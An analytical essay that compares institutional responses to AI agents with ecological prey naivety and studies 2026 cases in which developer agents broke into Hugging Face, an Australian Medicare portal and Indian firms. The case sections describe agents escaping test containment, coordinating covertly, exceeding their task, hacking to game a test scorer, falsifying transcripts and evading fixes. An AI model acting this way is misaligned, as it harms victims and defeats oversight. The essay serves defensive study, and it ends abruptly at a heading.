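# Whether human institutions would be naive toward novel AI agents

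## Prey naivety and how to test an institution for it

Prey naivety is an animal's failure to defend itself effectively against a predator that neither it nor its ancestors have encountered. Ecologists use the idea to explain why predators introduced by people tend to do more harm than native ones. *Novel predators emit novel cues* (Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found they do about twice as much. The kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, is an extreme case. It nests on the ground, gives mating calls that are easy to trace, and had no history with predatory mammals. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) put the surviving population at 126 birds.

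Whether human institutions have a similar weakness toward AI agents is an open question. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an account. Its operator is the person or company that runs it. An unauthorised agent action is one that neither the operator nor the affected party permitted (the press often calls agents that take such actions "rogue"). Security teams, courts, regulators and identity systems have long dealt with human offenders but very little with agents like these. They might overlook the agents, notice them but respond in the wrong way, or start badly and learn quickly. Ecologists have had to distinguish the same possibilities in animals, and their methods are at least as useful here as their findings.

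### The four levels

Ecologists at first classed prey as either naive or not, depending on whether they recognised a new predator. Banks and Dickman (2007) divided naivety into three levels in *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*.

Level 1 naivety means that the prey does not recognise the threat, so it does not defend itself. Hard clams on the coast of New Jersey burrow deeper when they smell a predatory crab. In *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, Papacostas and Freestone (2019) kept clams beside caged crabs of several species for a week and measured how deep they burrowed. The clams dug deepest beside the native blue crab. Beside the Asian shore crab, which had reached the area only 25 to 30 years earlier, they lay no deeper than clams with no crab nearby. In a further experiment, shore crabs ate twice as many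 clams at the shallow depth as at the depth that clams choose near a blue crab.

At level 2, the prey recognises the threat but uses the wrong kind of defence. European water voles have an innate fear of the American mink and hide in their burrows, but a female mink is small enough to follow them in. Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010) give this example in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions*, and count such a mismatch as the worst case because the prey goes to the effort of hiding and is eaten anyway.

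Prey with level 3 naivety use the right kind of defence, but it is too weak or too slow. Carthey and Blumstein give the example of an animal that runs away from a new predator that runs faster.

*Naïveté in novel ecological interactions* (Carthey and Banks, 2014) reviewed the three-level scheme and considered extending it. Carthey and Blumstein credit the paper with level 4 naivety, in which the defender over-responds and the defence itself does harm. For example, an animal that hides long after the danger has gone loses feeding time. It can go hungry even if it recognises the newcomer and survives every encounter with it, so level 4 is not a further step from ignorance to competence.

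### Why recognition fails

Animals react to cues, such as a smell, a shape or a way of moving. Sih and colleagues picture the possible cues as a map on which each familiar predator is a point with a circle around it. Prey respond with alarm to anything whose cues fall inside a circle, but not to a newcomer whose cues fall outside all of them, however dangerous it is.

The size of the circles matters as much as their position. Prey that rely on specific cues, such as the scent of one kind of fish, have small circles. They waste little effort on false alarms but miss unfamiliar predators. Prey that rely on general cues, such as chemicals from injured animals or the sight of any large moving object, detect more unfamiliar predators but also flee from many harmless things. Sih and colleagues expect the balance to depend on which mistake does more harm. Prey can safely be selective about what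 alarms them only if they can escape at the last second.

Cox and Lima (2006), in *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*, supplied the idea of the predator archetype, meaning all the predators that prey can hold off with the same set of defences. A predator's appearance is only a rough guide to its archetype. Cox and Lima used the idea to explain why freshwater prey are often naive while land animals on the continents seldom are. They argued that past migrations mixed the continental faunas, leaving few types of predator that these land animals have never met.

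A survey of suburban gardens suggests that prey may apply their experience of one predator to a similar one. Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, asked residents near national parks in Sydney how often bandicoots, small native marsupials, dug holes in their lawns at night. Across 197 usable replies, yards with dogs had fewer diggings than yards without pets, but yards with cats did not. Bandicoots have lived with the dingo, a close relative of the domestic dog, for about 4,000 years, and with cats for only about 150. Most of the pets slept indoors, so the dogs had not simply chased the bandicoots away. The evidence on cats is weaker, since cats roam and a yard with a cat may be no more dangerous than the next. Island bandicoots are naive toward dogs, unlike those on the mainland, according to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current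 Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, which also fits the idea that experience with dingoes carries over to dogs.

*Eco-evolutionary experience in novel species interactions* (Saul and Jeschke, 2015) developed the broader concept behind such cases. Eco-evolutionary experience is what a species has gained from past interactions and may or may not be able to apply to a new one. Carthey and Blumstein turned the concept into a decision tree. They ask whether the prey has any history with this predator. If it has none, they ask whether it has a history with others of the same archetype and, failing that, whether the newcomer carries some general sign of danger, such as large forward-facing eyes or the sulphurous smell of digested meat. The prey recognises the predator in seven of the tree's eleven outcomes.

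Recognising a new predator is not enough to save the prey, however, and how the prey recognises it matters. If the predator belongs to a familiar archetype, the old defence works by definition, and the main risk is overreaction. If the prey has detected only a general sign of danger, it knows that something is wrong but may use a defence meant for a different predator. Carthey and Blumstein say that their predictions still need formal testing, but the distinction is clear and applies equally well to a security team.

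### Prey that cope, and invaders that blunder

*Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, Ramp and colleagues, 2024) reports a test for naivety toward foxes among small mammals in Australia, where most ecologists would have expected to find it. People brought the red fox to Australia in the 19th century, and researchers have since blamed it for the extinction of ten or more native mammals. The team set out trays of sand mixed with peanut fragments in deserts in Australia, Israel and North America, and filmed the small mammals that came to feed. They then placed either fox droppings or the dung of a local herbivore beside each tray. Small mammals had lived alongside foxes for a little over a century at the Australian sites and probably for more than 10,000 years at the others. If the Australian animals were naive, they should have reacted less to the fox droppings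 than the animals elsewhere did, or in some visibly worse way.

They did not. Small mammals in all three regions became more vigilant at the smell of fox, and the team found no difference between the fox's native range and Australia. The Australian animals also cut short their time at fox-scented trays, while the others lengthened theirs, but in no region did the scent change how many nuts the animals ate. When the team pooled their results with earlier work, 80 experiments on 27 species in all, prey of introduced foxes were about as wary as prey of native ones. (Wooster and colleagues credit Banks and Dickman with all four levels of naivety; Moseby (2015), like Carthey and Blumstein, counts three in the 2007 letter.)

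Wooster and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Species that failed to recognise foxes may have died out before anyone could test them, in which case the experiment sampled only the survivors. The experiment also tested responses to droppings beside a tray, not to a live fox. The method therefore detects level 1 naivety well, but is poor at detecting a defence that would fail in a real chase.

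Researchers have offered two explanations for how the survivors became wary. Wooster and colleagues infer rapid adaptation. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) also found that Australian mammals consistently recognise foxes, and suggested that thousands of years with the dingo may have prepared them. But *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) analysed 134 experiments and found that prey were no warier of introduced predators with close native relatives than of those without. Both explanations fit how the mammals behave today. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how the mammals behaved when foxes first arrived, which nobody recorded.

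Wallach and colleagues accept that prey are naive at first contact but dispute that the naivety lasts. Burrowing bettongs, a small marsupial, became warier within 18 months of exposure to cats. Prey can also lose their wariness. Northern quolls that had lived for 13 years on an island without dingoes or cats responded less to the scent of both than mainland quolls did.

The invader can be naive too. Sih and colleagues note that a predator in a new place is unfamiliar with both its prey and its own enemies there, and may suffer a "novelty disadvantage"; many introduced predators never establish themselves. One example is the Asian shore crab, which benefits from the naivety of clams. When Papacostas and Freestone exposed it to the smell of an adult blue crab, which eats it, it fed less but kept moving, while the two more experienced kinds of crab stayed still. They then tethered crabs of all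 three kinds on the seabed for a day. Predators ate every shore crab and only one of each of the other kinds, but the trial used only eleven crabs.

An AI agent could blunder in the same way, by tripping an alarm that any experienced burglar would avoid. Catching a clumsy agent doesn't show that an institution would catch a skilled one. Sih and colleagues also suggest that a rare invader may adapt faster than its hosts, because it deals with them constantly while most of them seldom meet it. If that holds for AI agents, an institution's early success in stopping them is only weak evidence that it will keep stopping them over the next year.

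### Questions to put to an institution

An institution's first encounter with a kind of threat is the first time that kind of threat affects it. An investigator can turn the four levels of naivety into questions and answer them from logs, incident reports and dates.

1. Who noticed, and when? The detection lag is the time from an event to the moment the affected institution knows of it. If the institution heard of the intrusion from the agent's operator, or never heard of it, it was naive at level 1.
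2. In what category did staff put the event? They might have recorded a software fault, a burst of odd traffic, a human intruder, or an agent acting without permission.
3. Which procedure started? A procedure that could not have worked against an agent, even if staff had carried it out perfectly, points to level 2.
4. Did the procedure stop the harm, and at what price? The right measure taken too late is level 3. A measure that also locked out thousands of legitimate users may be level 4. If the agent simply finished its task, or its operator switched it off, the institution's defence did not stop it.
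5. What had changed by the next encounter? The adaptation lag is the time from a first encounter to a changed defence that is in force. An announcement or a draft rule does not end it.

Staff can put an intruder in the wrong category and still stop it. If they mistake an AI agent for a human thief and cancel the stolen password, they shut the agent out just as well, because the thief and the agent belong to the same archetype for that defence. The mistake matters when it leads staff to use a measure that depends on the intruder being human, such as a threat of prison.

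In the fox study, Wooster and colleagues compared the response to an introduced predator with the response to a native one. A test of an institution can use a similar control by comparing how it handles an agent with how it handles a human intruder who did similar things. A company that takes months to discover both has poor security, but it is naive only if it does worse against the agent because the agent is new to it.

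The record of cases will also underrepresent level 1 failures, which are failures of recognition, because investigators can study only the encounters that somebody noticed. The bias in the fox study hides the same kind of failure, because ecologists can test only the species that survived.

### Three predictions

One prediction is that institutions will fail to recognise agents. An agent that works through a valid account, at an ordinary pace and with ordinary software, may show none of the signs that institutions already treat as alarming. If this is right, institutions will take a long time to detect agents and will usually learn of them from outsiders. Frequent early detection by the victims' own staff would be strong evidence against the prediction.

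Others would expect institutions to notice AI agents well enough but then use defences built for humans, which is the water vole's error. Much of the legal and identity system is designed for offenders with a body, a name and something to lose. This prediction is borne out only if a defence fails because the intruder is not a person, since a defence first designed against people may work perfectly well against an AI agent.

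The optimistic prediction is that institutions will adapt fast. Its supporters can accept that institutions will do badly at the first encounter, as Wallach and colleagues accept for prey, and argue that they will improve afterwards. They can also appeal to cross-domain learning, the use of experience of one kind of threat to recognise or resist another, as the bandicoots may have done with dingoes and dogs. Security teams, for example, have met automated attacks before. If the prediction is right, adaptation lags will be short compared with the interval between encounters, and an institution that has never met an agent will do better because other institutions have met one. Unchanged defences at a second or third encounter would be evidence against the prediction.

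More than one of these predictions can be true, because institutions differ. A hospital may miss what a bank catches, and a security team may adapt in a week while the courts take years. The first two predictions are also about what happens during an encounter, while the optimistic one is mostly about what happens afterwards, so a case with no follow-up provides little evidence about it.

### Where the comparison is loose

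Moseby separates animals that have met no predators in their own lifetime, which is common in captivity, from species that have not evolved alongside a given predator. The second condition has no close equivalent in institutions, because they do not inherit their defences. An institution's knowledge is in its manuals, software, statutes and the memories of its staff. People can copy most of that to another organisation in days, but they can also lose it quickly when a team leaves or a budget shrinks. Unlike prey, people can prepare for a threat that nobody has yet met.

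In an institution, detecting a danger and responding to it may also fall to different people. When a vole smells a mink, the same animal detects the danger and runs from it. In a government department, a technician may see an odd log entry, a manager may decide it is not worth reporting, and a lawyer may hear about it months later. Saying that the department "recognised" the agent hides who noticed the signs and who, if anyone, responded. The level of naivety is a property of a particular office at a particular time, and different offices in one building can be at different levels.

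Many institutions also meet the same agents at once, and unlike clams, they can warn each other. If one victim notices what happened and is willing to publish it, the warning can protect thousands of others before they encounter the agent. But an agent can try the same method on thousands of targets in an afternoon, far more than a mink could. Developers may also replace the agent with a different model before the warning has spread, whereas prey that survive a new predator can expect to meet roughly the same animal next time.

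## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the servers behind the site and kept their access until the company's security team cut them off on Monday. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents in a test of hacking ability and had not meant them to leave the test environment. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a group of corporate security chiefs called the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, which let readers compare what Hugging Face believed at the time with what was happening.

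### From first access to cut-off

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had less time to notice the intrusion than those dates suggest, because the agents spent the first two days getting out of OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base on a third party's system. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report also dates the compromise to 11–13 July.

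Most of the damage happened much faster than that. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents took 1,135 actions on the Friday, mostly looking around, and 7,677 on the Saturday. OpenAI found that the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

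An AI system alerted Hugging Face to the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it uses a language model to separate real warning signs from the daily noise in its security data, and that a correlation between several signs exposed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the later reconstruction, however, several monitoring tools had picked up parts of the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was running. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, wrote for the training institute SANS that each early probe had looked too minor to pass on to a human. These accounts can all be true if the correlation worked but came late.

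The length of the delay is uncertain because the disclosure gives no times for the first alert or for a responder's first action over the weekend. Hugging Face said it had since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not been reliable before. The delay was at most two and a half days, the time between first access and cut-off. Someone probably began responding sooner, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one of their routes.

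### What Hugging Face recognised

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", and that this matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that nonsensical behaviour was one of several signs that the intruder was not human. The post-mortem lists others, including many actions running in parallel, pointless repetition and log entries that the agents had made up. Hugging Face had therefore correctly identified the intruder as an AI agent system within three days of cutting it off, without help from the operator.

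Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and said it could not tell which model was involved. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. A jailbroken hosted model runs on its provider's servers but has been tricked into ignoring its safeguards, while an open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone, with no provider to enforce rules. In fact, a developer was running its own models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. Hugging Face had come close in noticing that the agents seemed to be using software built for security research.

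Both of Hugging Face's guesses allow for a person who chose a model and directed it to attack the company. The word "autonomous" does not rule this out, because an agent can carry out every step by itself after a criminal has told it what to steal. Hugging Face also wrote of "offensive tooling" that makes a long campaign cheaper to run, which suggests a tool that a person uses. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published the day before OpenAI came forward, anticipated that nation-state hackers and cybercriminals would build such systems of their own. Neither the disclosure nor the Axios article raised the possibility that no human had directed the attack. The post-mortem did state this plainly, but it appeared on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement. People at Hugging Face may have discussed the idea in private.

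OpenAI had not thought of it either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, on the basis of a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.)

Failing to recognise the intruder as an escaped test hardly affected containment, since cancelling a stolen password shuts out an AI agent as well as a human thief. It mattered more for deciding whom to warn. A victim that suspected an escaped test could have telephoned the few companies able to run one. OpenAI's agents were still running on 19 July, when some of them took deeper control of OpenAI's own systems. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, they established that Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear when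 Hugging Face's staff had first noticed the name.

Hugging Face also relied on the ordinary assumption when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as it would have after any burglary. It had done so by 16 July. Five days later, the intrusion turned out to have come from an experiment by OpenAI, a business partner. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and quoted the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. No outcome of the complaint has become public. Whether anyone could be criminally liable for an attack that nobody ordered is a separate legal problem.

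### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the agents had done. They first tried leading AI models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs on those machines. With the model's help, they did in hours what would usually have taken days, though Hugging Face did not say how much time it had lost to the refusals.

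The safeguards hindered Hugging Face but did not slow the attack, because OpenAI had reduced the equivalent restrictions on its own models for the test. This is closest to level 4 naivety, in which a defence does harm, except that the harm fell on Hugging Face rather than on the companies that had built the defence. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

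The safeguards would presumably have refused to analyse a human intruder's attack code as well, but the agents left much more material to analyse. A responder can often read through a human intruder's few hundred commands without help, but nobody could practically reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand.

OpenAI (2026) responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. This was sensible, but it came after the intrusion and covered one victim. If noze is right that the refusals Hugging Face met came from another company's models, the programme would not have helped with those.

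The agents also left confusing evidence. Hugging Face's responders found monologues that the agents had written to themselves and scattered test code that looked just like the backdoors intruders leave to get back in. Hugging Face at first spoke of separating real effects from "decoy activity", which implies an intention to mislead. According to Lee, the agents had fabricated evidence in bulk without meaning to. Since the responders could not tell test code from real backdoors, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Lee argued that most response plans rest on an unstated assumption that the attacker pauses to think, gets tired of failing and leaves true traces. He also warned readers to discount his enthusiasm for the post-mortem, since he had helped to write it.

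### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had much earlier chances than Hugging Face to recognise what its agents were doing, and the OpenAI report lists them. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server meant for distributing software, and by the end of the month some had used it to reach the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation that were using the server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

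On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials that day, and added further restrictions on 6 July. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

An alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, finally led OpenAI to discover its connection to the intrusion. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. The two companies then realised that they might be investigating the same incident.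 OpenAI announced its responsibility the following day, 21 July.

In that first statement OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have thought it meant that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, sources told Reuters that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in the Reuters story without specifying them, but the dates in its own later report support the sources' claim.

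Better monitoring might have prevented the intrusion. Qasim Mithani, who runs the security firm depthfirst, noted in The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* that OpenAI had admitted its monitoring systems were not active during the incident. He said that active monitoring could have flagged the agents' behaviour more than a day before the breach. He presumably meant the systems that monitor OpenAI's public models, because its network security tools were active and raised alerts. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

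The company that left the safeguards off made this judgement with hindsight, and a flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and people investigated and correctly traced the activity to the agents, but they let the run continue. They apparently thought the misbehaviour was part of the hacking test.

### How many agents, and what they wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on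 Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

The agents' apparent motive was so odd that no victim could have been expected to guess it. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate the string without breaking into anything, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had at first said that they were after the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that this was the lesser motive.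 As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked the record, so the agents could have submitted the string and passed.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the period that the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. The researchers also had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material in some 1,300 very long transcripts. Around 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents under study had falsified, in what looked like small trials of a way to fool the scorer, and the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. This should worry an operator that plans to supervise its agents by reading their transcripts, even though these agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and showed no sign of having human readers in mind.

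The motive did affect what the agents took. According to noze, the agents are confirmed to have accessed five datasets, all containing solutions to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, and the models and datasets that customers use were unaffected. OpenAI's later report adds a private file from a user's account and four private code repositories. Even so, the agents took little for intruders with administrator-level control. A criminal with the same access could have tampered with software that many developers download.

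### Scoring the two companies

Level 3, the right defence applied too slowly, best describes Hugging Face's response. The agents had administrator-level control by early Sunday and kept some access until Monday. Level 1 does not fit, because Hugging Face's own systems and staff detected the intrusion at most two and a half days after it began and put it in the right category. Level 2 does not fit either, because the main procedures they used, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, work against agents as well as people.

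The weakness exposed by the intrusion was only partly specific to AI agents. The configuration errors that let the agents spread were ordinary, and a company that fails to connect its alerts over a weekend would miss a human intruder too. But a human team would probably have needed longer than 13 hours to get as far, so a response on Monday might have come in time.

Hugging Face also deserves only part of the credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, stopped around the start of 12 July for unexplained reasons. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards. Their transcripts confirm that the remaining agents lost access on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it cut them off.

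OpenAI scores worse as an operator. It discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face nine days after the break-in, and only because Hugging Face had already done its own investigation. The decision of 27 June is harder to place on the scale. Staff recognised that agents were behaving in a way nobody had intended but did not treat it as a threat, which for practical purposes is level 1.

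Hugging Face had closed the original entry points, tightened its controls and improved its alerting by 16 July, five days after the break-in. That is a very short adaptation lag, though no later intrusion has yet shown whether the new defences work. OpenAI adapted even faster in early July, changing its defences within about a day of finding the compromised server, but its agents got round them almost as soon as the tests restarted. That episode shows that adapting quickly helps little if the new defence blocks only the last route an agent used.

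### Why this was a favourable case

Few victims would have been as well prepared as Hugging Face. It already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and its staff could install another during the emergency and use it to decode the attack. More than 130 people signed the reconstruction of 27 July. They also work with AI agents every day, so they could easily suspect that an agent was responsible. A commenter on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations without the hardware to run their own model were supposed to do. Another replied that a fairly modest set of machines would be enough. That may be true, but these organisations would still need someone on staff who knows how to set the machines up.

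The agents also made the intrusion easier to detect and investigate. They were noisy and repetitive, they left their reasoning in the logs, and they were looking for test material at a company that could recognize it. Their operator admitted responsibility the day after it learned what had happened, and it shared its evidence. A quieter agent that used a valid password to log in to a hospital's records and took one file would have given the staff far less to notice.

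## The Australian Medicare portal and other intrusions that victims did not notice

Three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Nobody in Australia noticed, and Services Australia, which runs the site, learned of the intrusion 84 days later from an email OpenAI had sent it. On 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, government services minister Katy Gallagher tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, takes much of its timeline from these documents.

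### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on Friday 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States, the date many reports give), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an old website where researchers look up aggregated figures. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

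| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber security centre | 88 |
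| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the intrusion | 97 |

Most of the 84-day detection lag arose at OpenAI. The company took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records, and it found it only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted a review of billions of agent runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles,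 in person during those weeks and did not raise the matter. OpenAI's email notifying Australia then sat unread for 35 and a half hours.

Services Australia might never have known about the intrusion without the email. Kwon agreed with this suggestion at the hearing, and nothing in the timeline contradicts him. This is a clear case of level 1 naivety, at least when judged by who noticed.

The government was responsible for the delay after that. Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, on the fifth day after the email arrived, Information Age reported in September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until the ninth day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used an unacceptable channel. Both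 complaints were fair, but his own government had set up the inbox for security warnings and took more than a week to pass this one to his office.

### A confession in the inbox for flaw reports

OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Many organisations have one, mainly for independent security researchers. A researcher usually reports a flaw privately and gives the owner time to fix it before anyone exploits it. The owner's staff check that the flaw is real, since many reports are mistaken, and then repair it. Such reports seldom need to go to ministers, and Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day.

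The email suited the inbox only too well. It was five paragraphs long, and it notified the agency of a security vulnerability that OpenAI had identified while reviewing its models' activity. It went on to explain that a model had used the flaw to read internal files and settings, and to create a small test file on the server. A reader who took this in would have understood that the intrusion had already happened. But the message had the form of a helpful tip from a stranger, complete with an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. (Guardian Australia's source said that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of it, though people checked the final version and sent it.)

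The staff handled it as they would have handled such a tip. They began to triage it on the Friday and started "initial validation" on the Monday, when the agency's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, told other technology executives that his team was looking into a potential vulnerability. On the Tuesday they confirmed the flaw with the help of specialists who test systems by attacking them. Information Age describes this as when things escalated.

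Validation was a reasonable first step, because an email from a stranger claiming to be OpenAI might be a hoax. The staff were also strengthening the system's defences while they checked. But the procedure gave them no reason to ask where else the agent had been, or who in government should be speaking to OpenAI. Those questions mattered, because OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The response therefore has an element of level 2 naivety (the wrong kind of defence).

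OpenAI shares the blame for the misclassification, since it chose both the address and the wording. The inbox also had no category for an operator reporting a break-in by its own agent. Intruders do not normally write to their victims, and researchers who do write are not normally sent by a company whose software has just broken in by itself. But the misclassification does not explain the whole delay. A weekend fell between the first reading and the start of validation, and the national cyber centre knew for about four days before the coordinator did. A message that began "our AI system broke into your server" might have moved faster, but it would have gone through the same offices.

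### How little the agent took

The portal was separate from the systems that hold Australians' medical records. OpenAI described the information its agent accessed as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up a way to return. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese also said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". Marles called the impact relatively minor.

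Much of this reassurance rests on OpenAI's review of its own agent, although the government also started a forensic investigation, and it covers only that agent. Anyone on the internet could have used the same flaw without a password, and an agency that missed this intruder cannot assume there were no others. According to the later timeline, the agent also tried to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute's controls blocked it, apparently without anyone recognising the source of the attempt. Marles had said in September that the agent's contact with the other sites, including the institute's, appeared entirely normal.

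The government reviewed its procedures and proposed mandatory incident reporting for AI developers only after the encounter (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

### Victims in India

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyberattacks, published the advisory *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*. AI developers had told the agency that their agents had strayed into the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material, so these intrusions were potentially more harmful than the one in Australia.

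None of the organisations had detected the access, and all of them learned of it from the developer after an internal review, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026). The Business Standard journalist Aashish Aryan also reported that none had detected it, but wrote the next day in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) that "most" had not known. "None" is probably correct, since ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), which reproduces much of the advisory's wording, also reports it.

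The agents got in using passwords and digital keys that the organisations had left in application settings and public code, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Security systems are unlikely to flag a working key. Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis told Aryan that such access sets off no alarms, which fits the prediction that institutions will fail to recognise agents. In some of these cases, agents found the same exposed key again and reused it in separate operations. The victims were unlikely to have replaced the key after the first intrusion because they did not know it had happened.

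CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims. The Indian Express noted that it also did not say which sectors were affected or how long the access lasted. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a detection lag for India, or tell whether some of these organisations also appear in the developers' own counts.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

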